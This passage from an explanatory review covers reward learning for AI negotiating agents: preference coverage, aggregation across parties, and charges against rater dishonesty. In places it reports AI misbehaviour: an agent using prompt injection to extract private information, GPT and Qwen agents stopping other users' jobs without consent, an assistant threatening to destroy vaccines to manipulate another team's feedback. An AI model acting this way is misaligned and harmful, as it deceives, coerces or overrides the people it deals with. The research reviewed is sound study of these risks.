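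Those impressions came from models. To check them, Vaccaro and colleagues had 259 people negotiate with the agents, 1,550 times in all, and found a correlation of 0.54 between the people's impressions and the agents'. The researchers take this as a sign that people and models experience negotiations similarly, but a friendly conversation may simply leave both sides with a good impression. A stricter test would have a person and a model judge the same negotiation from the same side.

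## Collecting comparisons from several parties with different interests

In Project Deal, each participant rated only their own side of a deal. A developer who wanted the score to reflect every party could ask each of them to compare the same two negotiations. Each comparison would produce one label per party, since the buyer might prefer the first negotiation and the seller the second. The developer could train a reward model for each party on these labels, using the usual Bradley-Terry formula, and then look for an equilibrium between the parties or combine their rewards into one score.

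### Comparisons that miss one-sided changes

In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked what a fixed set of such comparisons must contain to make finding an equilibrium possible. Data that cover the best policy well are enough for a single agent, but Zhang and colleagues prove that data covering only the equilibrium are not enough for several agents.

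For example, suppose raters in the hats-and-books game only compare "both restrained", which earns each party 100, with "both greedy", which earns each 55. Both parties prefer restraint. They would give the same answers if being greedy while the other party was restrained earned 60 instead of 105, but in that game neither party in a restrained pair would gain by switching to greed. A developer with only these comparisons can't tell the two games apart. An agent trained on them may learn restraint and then meet a counterpart that has learned to earn the extra 5 points by being greedy.

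The missing comparison is between "both restrained" and "only A greedy". A prefers "only A greedy" by 5 points, and B prefers "both restrained" by 50. If 10 points count as one unit of reward, B will choose "both restrained" in 99% of comparisons, but A will choose "only A greedy" in just 62%, so the developer needs many answers to detect A's preference.

Zhang and colleagues' proof uses two zero-sum games in which each player has two moves. The data cover two of the four combinations of moves, and both are worth 0.5 in both games. But the equilibrium is one of these combinations in the first game and the other in the second. Whatever policy the developer picks, in at least one of the games the players' gains from changing their own policy while the other's stays fixed would total at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

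An equilibrium can be learned if the data cover it and every case in which one party alone departs from it, which Zhang and colleagues call unilateral coverage. This takes far less data than covering every combination of strategies. Five parties with ten strategies each can produce 100,000 combinations, but an equilibrium and the one-party departures from it make up only 46. However, the developer doesn't know the equilibrium in advance, and so doesn't know which 46 to collect. A practical approach would be to start from several plausible ways of behaving and vary one party at a time.

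The equilibrium can still be bad when the data has good coverage. In a single round of hats and books, a developer with perfect data would find that the equilibrium is mutual greed. To see that both sides could do better, the developer would need comparisons with mutual restraint, which the theorem doesn't require.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with small networks in four simulated games. These included Overcooked, in which two agents prepare food together, and Reference, in which each agent has to find a target that only the other knows. A program generated the preferences from the games' scores. The researchers kept the amount of data constant and changed the mix.

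| Games in the data | Overcooked score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| All by experts | 3.4 | −29.0 |
| Three quarters by experts, one quarter random | 35.3 | −18.8 |
| Half by experts, one quarter with one weaker player, one quarter random | 221.8 | −18.8 |
| Equal shares of these three kinds and games by weaker players only | 238.9 | −18.9 |

Games with one weaker player made a large difference in Overcooked but none in Reference, where adding random games was enough. In the other two games, the mix mattered less than the precision of the play or hardly mattered. The agents also needed a penalty for moves that were rare in the data, much like Cicero's penalty for unusual play. Without it, they scored zero in Overcooked. The experiments support using varied data, but they don't test parties with opposed interests, because the agents being trained were always on the same side and the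 method maximised the sum of their predicted rewards.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to data in which an attacker has altered some of the comparisons. If the data cover all behaviour, the worst-case error grows roughly in proportion to the altered share. If they cover only the equilibrium and changes to it by one party at a time, the error grows with the square root of that share. The square root of 1% is 10%, so a small amount of tampering could do much more harm when coverage is narrower.

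### One reward model for people who disagree

The simplest way to train one reward model that scores deals for everyone is to pool all the comparisons and ignore who made them. Suppose two buyers would each gain 2 units from deal X instead of deal Y, and a seller would lose 6. X is worse by 2 units in total. But each buyer will choose X in 88% of comparisons and the seller will almost never choose it, so X wins 59% of the pooled comparisons and the reward model will score it 0.36 higher than Y. The size of the seller's loss barely affects the score because the seller can't reject X in more than 100% of comparisons, however large the loss.

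Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that a model trained on pooled comparisons ranks outcomes by their Borda count, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers an outcome to a random alternative from the dataset. This ranking can favour an outcome that nobody likes much. In one example, there are three equal groups of readers. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the opposite tastes, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but the medium one wins 50.3% of comparisons with either.

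The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, first place switches from one reply to another when a third reply's share of the dataset rises from 2% to 4%. They also checked 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking in 306 of them and the top answer in 136.

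More anonymous data would not help, because the 59% for deal X could also come from a population in which everyone prefers X by 0.36, and then X would be the better deal. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the ranking of options by average reward without some information about who gave which answer. A developer who asks buyers and sellers separately already has that information.

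Shirali and colleagues also give a reason to use the average. Suppose A values outcome X at 6 and outcome Y at 5, while B values X at 3 and Y at 9. A rule that helps whoever is worst off picks Y, because the lower value is 5 for Y and 3 for X. Now add 10 to both of B's values. B's choices stay the same, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between values. But the rule now picks X, because the lower value is 6 for X and 5 for Y. The total favours Y by 5 in both cases. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums have this stability, and the average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally. They add that the choice of weights is a social question as well as a technical one.

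Even an equally weighted average does not give everyone equal influence, because the formula treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences. A careful or stubborn rater will therefore seem to care more than one who wavers.

Shirali and colleagues then looked for a consistent method of training a policy towards the average without reward models, meaning one that would find the right policy given unlimited data. Such a method exists if every type of rater judges every pair of outcomes, but it uses only the pairs on which all of them agree. A and B both choose X with probability of about 0.0018 and both choose Y with probability of about 0.268. The ratio of these probabilities is e^(−5), which gives exactly the difference of 5 between the totals. But A and B agree in 27% of comparisons, so this method discards the other 73%.

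With more than three types of rater, every consistent method of this kind has to discard all disagreements. That would lose a lot of data in bargaining, where the parties often want opposite things. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores and relabel the data with the average. This uses every comparison but requires more training and storage. For a buyer and a seller, it requires only one more reward model.

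Some disagreement comes from raters who answer inconsistently rather than from conflicting interests. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets and found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Developers should therefore check that each party would give the same answer if asked again before combining the parties' answers.

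### Raters who exaggerate

Adding up reported rewards gives each party a reason to exaggerate. Suppose A values outcome X at 6 and Y at 5, while B values X at 3 and Y at 9. If both report honestly, Y wins 14 to 9. If A falsely reports 10 for X and 0 for Y, X wins 13 to 9. A gains 1 from the lie, and B loses 6.

A charge can remove the incentive to misreport. The developer works out what the others would have got if A had not taken part, and A pays for whatever they lose. Without A, the developer would choose Y, which is worth 9 to B. A's false report leads to X, which is worth 3 to B, so A pays 6. X is worth 6 to A, so A ends up with 0. An honest report would have left A with 5 and nothing to pay. When both are honest, B pays 1, because without B the developer would choose X, which A prefers by 1. Economists call this the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism.

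Raters who only choose between two outcomes can exaggerate too. If A would honestly choose X in 73% of comparisons, A can choose it every time and seem to care far more. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that if raters could change only the direction of their choices, and not the strength, RLHF would approach a voting rule that nobody can benefit from manipulating. But the developer would no longer know how strongly people feel, and A's vote for X would cancel B's vote for Y.

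In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply a VCG charge to groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, for whom a company trains a single model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the company trains the model to maximise the groups' total reward minus a drift penalty. Sun and colleagues prove that without a charge, groups can profit from lying in most circumstances. For example, a group that sees some value in every reply gains by understating the value of the one it likes least. With the charge, each group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

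The proof assumes that groups care only about their reward minus what they pay, and that the company can find the best model for any set of reports. The company also puts all the reward models on a common scale, for instance by setting each group's highest value to 1. Scaling alone doesn't stop the lie in the example. A's true values become 1 and 0.83, and B's become 0.33 and 1, but A can still make X win by reporting 1 and 0.

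Calculating the charges takes one extra training run per group, with that group left out, so ten groups need eleven runs. Sun and colleagues suggest either using versions of the model saved during the main run, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which can make some charges negative.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, ask raters for probabilities instead of choices. In their example, one rater's honest probabilities for two answers are 60% and 40%, and every other rater's are 20% and 80%. A cautious rule takes the lowest probability given to each answer, 20% and 40%, and scales these up to 33% and 67% so that they add up to 100%. If the first rater instead reports 87% and 13%, the result becomes 60% and 40%, which is that rater's real opinion, however many other raters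 there are. To discourage this, Park and colleagues charge each rater according to how far their report moves the result away from the other raters' opinions.

They assume that raters care only about the charge and how close the result is to their own opinion. They also assume that someone can impose the charge, and suggest that a government could do so through taxes or an AI company through lower pay. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts and performance tests are not feasible with ordinary anonymous users. Charges might be easier to impose in a market where agents trade, since the market could add them to its fees.

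VCG charges also don't prevent parties from lying together. Suppose two parties with A's values both report 10 for X and 0 for Y. X wins by 23 to 9. If either party were removed, X would still win by 13 to 9, so neither pays. Each gains 1, and B still loses 6. A company could do the same with two agents that pretend to be independent.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what developers can do without charging raters. They show that a single dishonest rater can make the policy from an existing method almost arbitrarily bad, for example by claiming to care strongly about something no rater cares about. But rules that fully remove the incentive to lie can also do badly. By a classic theorem about voting, such a rule must follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. In the worst case, it achieves at most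 1/k of the best possible total benefit to the k raters.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a rule that removes most of the incentive for raters to misstate their preferences. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of an outcome, then takes the median for each feature. If five raters weight price at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the last rater claims 500, while the average would rise from 3 to 102. The results get closer to the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, so the rule works better for a large group than for one buyer and one seller.

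### Agents that manipulate each other's raters

An agent can also corrupt another agent's training signal by manipulating the person who supplies it. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, consider two teams, each with a person and an AI assistant. The assistants learn their goals from what the people do. One assistant may gain by manipulating the other team's person so that the other assistant learns the wrong goal.

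In one example, the teams produce two types of vaccine. The people say which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. If a person puts a weight of θ on type one and 1 − θ on type two, 90 of type one are worth 90θ and the mixture is worth 50. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, in which case the person on the other team does best to give in and stop giving truthful feedback.

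Ward and colleagues propose training assistants with a Shared Value Prior, the assumption that all the people involved want similar things. An assistant can then learn what its own user wants from the other person's honest answers, and it would lose that information if it made threats.

In the vaccine example, the two people's weights are assumed to differ by at most 1/18. If an assistant's own person prefers type one, the assistant knows only that θ is above 1/2. If the other person honestly prefers type two, that person's weight is below 1/2, so θ must be below 1/2 + 1/18, or 5/9. At any such θ, 90 vaccines of type one are worth less than 50, so the assistant learns that the mixture is better for its own person. It would not have learned this if it had made the threat.

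Ward (2022) posted an informal version under the same title on the AI Alignment Forum. There, the researcher Rohin Shah called the assumption a temporary solution at best, because once an assistant has learned all it can about its own person, it no longer needs honest feedback from others and can start manipulating them. Ward agreed this was a problem and said he was not sure he endorsed the assumption, though he thought it was the right type of solution. He suggested keeping assistants uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling people's preferences as changing over time.

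The assumption can also be false. A seller wants a higher price than the buyer does, so an agent that treats the seller's wishes as evidence of the buyer's will learn the wrong goal. Even when the assumption is true, an agent that values information about other people may interrogate them to get it.

Ward's post also proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and does so regardless of what the person wants, an observer can't learn anything about the person's preferences from their behaviour. The same is true if no manipulation took place but the observer can't rule it out. A developer who asks both sides to rate a negotiation therefore needs some assurance that neither agent has pressured the raters.

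### Tests on language models

Researchers have tried some of these methods on language models, but with simulated parties and models that are small by current standards. Shirali and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on a public set of chatbot replies. A program labelled the replies for three invented types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. A reward model trained on pooled labels agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed in 93.9%. For policies trained directly, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers kept generating new answers for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test did not measure the effect of losing data when disagreements are discarded.

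Sun and colleagues used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless replies and one that wanted funny ones. To save computing, they chose among blends of two trained models instead of training a new one for every report. Without the charge, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or its difference from the other group. The charge cancelled this benefit, as it was designed to, so the more useful finding is that such simple lies worked without it. Park and colleagues used summaries to test their methods for learning individual raters' preferences, but they did not test their charge.

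*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) treats training on varied preferences as a game with several players and reports better results than other methods on tests of instruction-following and reasoning. These tests don't measure how a model treats a counterpart. Zhang and colleagues left language models to future work, and Nika and colleagues wrote in 2026 that research on human feedback for several interacting agents "remains remarkably limited". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still lists dishonest feedback as an unsolved problem.

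Project Swap already had much of what a larger test would need, including stored rankings and repeated runs. If Anthropic changed one agent at a time between runs, it could use the rankings to label the one-sided cases that Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires.

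## Whose welfare the raters should score

Honest comparisons from a buyer and a seller let a developer train a reward model for each. The developer must then decide how much each reward should count when training the agent. Suppose the agent could close any of four deals. The table lists each deal's score for the agent's principal, the counterpart and one outsider. A score of 0 means the person is as well off as with no deal.

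| Deal | Principal | Counterpart | Outsider | Sum of the two parties | Product of the two parties | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 11 | −4 | 14 | 33 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 7 | −4 | 13 | 42 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 30 | 11 |

Deal A is best for the principal, B has the highest sum for the two parties, C has the highest product, and D has the highest sum once the outsider is counted. Both parties gain from all four deals, so neither has to refuse any of them. Better bargaining skills would not help the agent decide which deal to aim for.

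### Comparing one person's points with another's

Adding scores assumes that a point means as much to the counterpart as to the principal. Suppose the counterpart uses bigger numbers, and the developer divides her scores by 4 to correct for this. The two-party sums become 9.25 for A, 5.75 for B, 7.75 for C and 7.25 for D, so A replaces B as the option with the highest sum. The products become 2.25, 8.25, 10.5 and 7.5, and C still has the highest product because the division shrinks every product by the same factor.

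The counterpart's own ranking can't show which scale is right, because both scales put her deals in the same order. A reward model's scale is also unreliable, because a rater who chooses inconsistently seems to care less. If a point counts as one unit of reward, she will choose C over D in 88% of comparisons. If tiredness makes her less consistent and the figure falls to 62%, her estimated rewards shrink to a quarter of their previous size, and a developer who added up the rewards would train the agent towards A instead of B.

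If the scores are amounts of money, everyone uses the same scale. But $4 may matter far more to a tenant than to a property company, so treating their dollars as equal is also an assumption about whose gains matter.

The product avoids the problem of scale, which is one attraction of the bargaining solution John Nash proposed in 1950. But it depends on where zero lies. Suppose the counterpart has another offer worth 4 points to her. Subtracting 4 from her scores for the four deals leaves −3, 7, 3 and 1. She would refuse A, and B now has the highest product, at 21, ahead of C with 18 and D with 6. Raters can't locate zero by comparing deals with each other, because that gives only the differences between scores, so they would also have to compare each deal with walking away. The product can't easily include the outsider either, because the outsider's score of 0 for A and D would make both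 products zero.

### An advocate for one side

The basic case for scoring only the principal's welfare is that someone who gets 3 points from deal B when she could have had 9 from deal A may well feel that her agent worked for the other side. Her agent also knows far more about her wishes than about the counterpart's, and the counterpart may have an agent of their own. Raters who score only one person's welfare don't have to weigh her gains against someone else's. Greedy counterparts exploited agents trained on a summed reward, and scoring only the principal avoids this problem.

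Courts rely on a similar division of labour, with a lawyer for each side, but they also have a judge. A negotiation usually has none, so a fair result depends on the two advocates being about equally good. In Project Deal the agents were unequal, and the people with weaker ones barely seemed to notice. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the negotiation competition at MIT, raises the same concern in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Colliander's (2026) article for the Swedish news site Realtid. She expects powerful models to help people who could never afford a representative, but warns that the gap will widen if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

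A supporter of one-sided scoring can reply that everyone should have a good agent, and that if one developer made its agents less loyal out of fairness, its customers would lose to everyone else's. That is a reasonable answer to unequal skill, but it doesn't address tactics, because a score that counts only one side's gains rewards any tactic that works. Colliander also describes an agent in Vaccaro's experiments that tried to obtain private information by prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message in the hope that the other model would obey them. A developer who penalises this has added a rule to protect the counterpart, so the score no longer depends on the principal alone.

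### Scoring everyone at the table

People who trade often are sometimes the buyer and sometimes the seller. Someone equally likely to be in either position would average 7 points from deal B and only 5 from deal A, so they would prefer that all agents maximise the sum. If the points are money, a payment can also make B at least as good as A for both parties. If the counterpart pays the principal 6, the principal ends up with 9, the same as in deal A, and the counterpart ends up with 5 instead of 1.

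But an agent trained on the sum has no reason to ask for that payment, because the total is 14 with or without it. Many people also stay on the same side of every deal. A tenant may never become a landlord, so an average over both roles doesn't reflect how she fares.

A developer can reduce the problem by giving the counterpart's points less weight than the principal's. If the principal's points have a weight of 1, A has the highest weighted sum when the counterpart's weight is below 0.5, C when it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and B when it is above 0.75. An agent trained with a weight of 0.6 would favour its principal without ignoring the counterpart. Someone still has to choose the weight, and the choice means little unless the two scales are comparable.

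#### One agent for all, or one each

Models already behave differently when they serve one person instead of a group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) ran 77 scenarios in which several users with different goals shared something scarce. In one arrangement, a single agent served all the users, and in another, each user had an agent that could exchange messages with the other agents. The study tested five deployed models and did not train any, so it doesn't show what models would learn from a joint score.

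The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. For the first two rows, 100% is the most valuable possible outcome. For the clinic, the figure is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time, counting only cases in which the patient who had to move also got a new appointment.

| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
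| A budget for overnight computing jobs | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Time to test and merge code before a release | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

In the remaining setting, where groups ordered food or booked lodging, one user made a specific request, such as asking to pay more than an even share so others could pay less. The single agent honoured that request about twice as often as the separate agents.

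These figures can't be attributed to selfishness alone, because the single agent also had every user's request in front of it, and the separate agents often failed by doing too little. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

The remedies give a better idea of the causes. For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value and get the most from the whole budget. With four or eight users, these teams did better than the single agent. Without the lead agent, they had lacked a shared order of priorities. At the clinic, the agents needed to serve their own patients better. Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment, while Sonnet 5 agents often suggested a waiting list or self-care. The researchers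 then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, use relevant information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% and 91.8%, well above the single agent's results.

Stronger advocacy therefore helped the whole group at the clinic, partly because the displaced patients could be seen at another time. A party who loses money to another has no similar way to recover the loss.

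The computing budget also shows a danger in rewarding only the total. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so training on the total would probably encourage interference, although the users whose jobs were affected might object. The total could be calculated only because the researchers had given every job a priority. Real users would have to agree on those priorities, or somebody would have to set them.

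#### Training towards a collective aim

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, did train a model to serve more than one party. Its goal was "Collective Agency", the continuing growth of everyone's capacity to act in a meaningful way. The idea combines knowledge, benevolence, power to carry out one's intentions, and vitality, meaning the ability to adapt and renew oneself. The researchers used a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and 1,100 invented dilemmas, such as who should get a hospital's last ventilator. The training had five steps:

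1. Two copies of the model receive a dilemma and opposed roles, such as cutting costs and maximising quality. Only one copy learns.
2. They talk for up to seven rounds. Each tries to increase Collective Agency and stay true to its role, while taking the other's aims into account.
3. After each round, GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
4. If they have, the learning copy writes up the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores it for Collective Agency from 0 to 5. If they never agree, the reward is 0.
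5. The pair makes eight attempts at each dilemma, and training makes the conversations from the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The score depends on the final write-up, but training changes only how the model talks beforehand. Anantaprayoon and colleagues considered summarising an agreement the easier skill. Like other ratings of a whole interaction, the score does not show which messages helped.

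The researchers compared this model with the untrained one and with a version that had learned the same aim by answering open-ended questions alone. GPT-5.2 judged the models' plans for 100 new conflicts. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order. The table shows how often the first model in each row won.

| Comparison | Resolving the conflict | Collective Agency |
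|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiating, against untrained | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Trained by answering alone, against untrained | 41.8% | 58.0% |
| Trained by negotiating, against trained by answering alone | 72.8% | 51.4% |

The model that had answered alone learned the aim but became worse at settling disputes. Its answers often fitted the aim but were impractical. This is evidence that a good goal is not enough if training never includes another party. It doesn't show that negotiation caused the improvement, because the two trained models had also practised on different questions and the researchers did not test the parts of their method separately. On open-ended questions with no conflict, the negotiating model won only 40.4% of comparisons for Collective Agency against the model that had answered alone.

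The negotiating model also reached agreement in 1.64 rounds on average, down from 2.07 before training. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that a faster agreement may be a premature compromise. They did not measure how well each plan served each side, which anyone scoring the welfare of both sides would need to know. The reward was one model's rating of how well a plan served a collective ideal, so a plan could score highly while giving one side very little.

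In one test, a therapist's client has confessed to a serious crime for which another person is in prison. The negotiating model proposed that the therapist guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, and claimed that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", but the client may refuse. The model judge still preferred this plan to the untrained model's, which it criticised for overpromising exoneration and leaving too much to the client. Both criticisms also apply to the plan it preferred. The prisoner, who has the most to lose if the client refuses, had no say in the judge's choice.

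### People outside the deal

Agreement between two parties is no evidence that a deal is good for anyone else. In deal C, the parties get 13 points in total, 2 more than in D, but an outsider loses 4. Two honest and considerate agents might choose C because each wants the other's principal to do well. Training agents to cooperate can increase the harm to outsiders, as when two sellers learn not to undercut each other. The outsider can't refuse the deal, so they depend on someone else to protect their interests.

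In practice, nobody in the negotiation knows the outsider's score, so a rater has to estimate it, and a mistake can change the ranking. If the rater thinks the outsider loses 2 points in deals B and C instead of 4, the three-person sum is highest for B, at 12. Outsiders are also hard to list. Buying a bicycle disappoints the next person who wanted it and takes a sale from another shop, but few people would want an agent to refuse the purchase for those reasons.

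The choice of whose welfare to score also affects who holds power. An agent that serves the public as it sees fit may override its principal based on a poor guess. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns its models against deciding privately what future society should choose. A company whose agents handle millions of purchases could shift a whole market by changing the weight its raters give to outsiders.

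One answer is to leave such judgments to laws and market rules. If the parties had to pay for the outsider's loss, their combined result would be 10 in deal B, 9 in C and 11 in D. An agent trained on the sum of the two parties' results would then choose D without estimating anyone's welfare. Tomašev and colleagues want markets for agents to include such charges. But someone must notice the harm and price it, and agents may trade faster than regulators can investigate.

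Raters can also ask narrower questions. The clinic score required only that a displaced patient get another appointment, and did not measure how annoyed the patient was. A developer could likewise ask whether a deal left an identifiable outsider without something they were entitled to. That would protect the owner of a stolen bicycle, but not a shop that loses customers to ordinary competition.

### The principal first, within limits

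An agent can put its principal first and still owe something to other people. To train such an agent, the developer rules out some deals and tactics, then scores the rest by the principal's result. If the only limit is that outsiders must not lose, A and D remain, and A scores higher, with 9 points for the principal against 6 for D. If the counterpart must also get at least 4 points, only D remains. Raters can apply the first limit by judging whether outsiders lose, but they need a scale to apply the second because it sets a minimum score.

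A training signal could express the limits as penalties. With a penalty of 10 for harming an outsider, the principal's scores for the four deals become 9, −7, −4 and 6. A penalty can apply to messages too. The buyer that falsely said it could "go no higher" for a bottle of cologne earned 0.79, and a penalty of 1 for lying would have reduced that to −0.21. The raters would then have to check statements against what the buyer knew, because they couldn't detect a lie from the deal's price alone.

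Anthropic and OpenAI both describe something close to this approach in public documents about their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from people whose interests Claude should give weight to, such as other people in a conversation. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests.

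Anthropic also describes how Claude should treat agents that work for someone else. Claude doesn't have to follow their instructions, and it should treat instructions in a document or a search result as information, not commands. It should be courteous to these agents if they are courteous in return, but it may be suspicious of them if they act with ill intent. It should still care about the wellbeing of the person an agent works for.

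These rules exclude the cologne buyer's lie, but they do not settle the choice between A and D. A lawyer could politely and honestly negotiate a deal that left the other side with 1 point. Someone else might think that being considerate means not taking the last few points from a person who has so little to gain. The constitution gives no rule for weighing the two parties' interests against each other, so Anthropic relies on Claude's judgment. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and says it plays a crucial role in training, but acknowledges that the model may not always live up to it.

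OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) gives more attention to the order in which instructions count. The company's fundamental rules come first, then its other rules, then instructions from developers and users. Text from tools and quotations has no authority of its own. A counterpart's message would usually reach the model in one of these forms, so the model would not have to obey "accept this price". One of OpenAI's stated goals is to prevent serious harm to "users or others", which covers outsiders, but a counterpart who merely gets a poor price has probably not suffered serious harm.

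OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This value could protect counterparts and outsiders more than a ban on serious harm would, since professional norms often require fair dealing.

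Mowshowitz finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, but OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from the highest level to user defaults, which users can explicitly override. Side effects often fall on outsiders, so a principal may now be able to switch off some of their protection. When Mowshowitz consulted Claude Opus, its assessment was that the change made no practical difference because of what users could already do. OpenAI also kept a ban on breaking the law among its highest rules. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Choosing between deals A and D would be one of those cases.

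#### What a lawyer owes the other side

Professions have long had to work out what a representative owes to people who are not clients. In October 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the company's thinking, reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers get a good deal for a client while respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Colliander and 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report, Anthropic is working on norms for negotiations between models and considering how often an agent should check back with its user, and how to make an agent wary of other agents without making it paranoid.

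Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. A signed mandate could settle some questions raters now have to guess at. The participant in Project Deal who wanted to seem "nice and not a haggler" could authorise his agent to give up a few dollars, while another user could insist on the best legal price. Neither document would bind the counterpart or an outsider, so the minimum an agent owes them must be set some other way.

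Lawyers are an imperfect model, because their clients can complain to a court or professional body and the lawyer can lose their licence. According to Colliander, Anthropic's report on Project Swap draws a related comparison with American finance, where stockbrokers must look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

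Limits on how ruthlessly an agent bargains leave its principal worse off, though perhaps only slightly. In Project Swap, agents told to be ruthless did only 0.02 better, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told to help everyone get a book they liked. That is encouraging, but the traders were colleagues swapping books they had brought to give away. The same consideration for the other side could cost the principal much more in a negotiation over a salary or a house.

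Limits give no credit for anything beyond the minimum. Once the counterpart has her 4 points, an agent has no reason to find a deal that gives her 11 and is no worse for its principal. Adding a small positive weight for her gains, such as 0.1, would fix this, because the agent would then pick the deal that was better for her when two deals were equally good for its principal.

### By what right raters decide

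Each of these positions needs raters, and a rater who prefers D to A helps decide how an agent will treat other people. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks what entitles raters to do this and describes three roles they might have: extensions of the designer's judgment, sources of evidence, or representatives with their own authority. The table applies these roles to deals that agents make.

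| Role | Who should rate | A suitable question | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designer would | Which deal better fits company policy? | Someone has misapplied the policy |
| Evidence | People who know the facts, or a cross-section of the public if the question is what the public thinks | Did this deal harm anyone outside it? | An error about the facts, or a real division in public opinion |
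| Authority | A random or representative group | Should an agent be able to make this deal? | A dispute that needs a fair procedure |

Raters who act as extensions of the company have no independent say. If the company wants its agents to favour the principal, the raters apply that policy to cases its staff have no time to judge. The company can test the raters against answers it has written itself, and it can overrule them. It therefore remains responsible when an agent leaves a counterpart with 1 point. A model judge fits this role most easily. For example, GPT-4o-mini applied a scoring guide that Anantaprayoon and colleagues had written, and nobody chose it to represent the people in the dilemmas.

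A rater's judgment is stronger evidence the more the rater knows about the question. A principal is usually the best source on whether she likes her snowboard, but she may know nothing about how the seller feels or whether the snowboard was stolen. Judgments from parties who gain by exaggerating are weaker evidence, even when they are about themselves. A specialist might establish that a deal leaves an outsider 4 points worse off. It is less clear that anyone can have evidence about how to weigh those 4 points against another person's gain. That depends on whether there is a moral fact to discover and whether some people are better at discovering it.

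People can have the authority to settle a dispute even if no answer is correct, as citizens do when they vote. Coyne thinks that a lone annotator has no such authority, but that a group could acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. A buyer and a seller can consent to a deal for themselves, but they have no comparable right to accept a loss on an outsider's behalf, however carefully the developer collects their preferences.

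The panel's role also changes what the developer does with its answers. Suppose 60% of a panel prefers D to A. If the panel is evidence of public opinion, the developer should keep the 60% split, and a Bradley-Terry model will score D about 0.41 higher than A. If the panel is deciding by majority vote, the developer could label the whole comparison as a win for D. Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual default, particularly when people vote on many issues and the losers have other chances to win. A small group harmed by many deals might lose every vote, so it would need additional protection.

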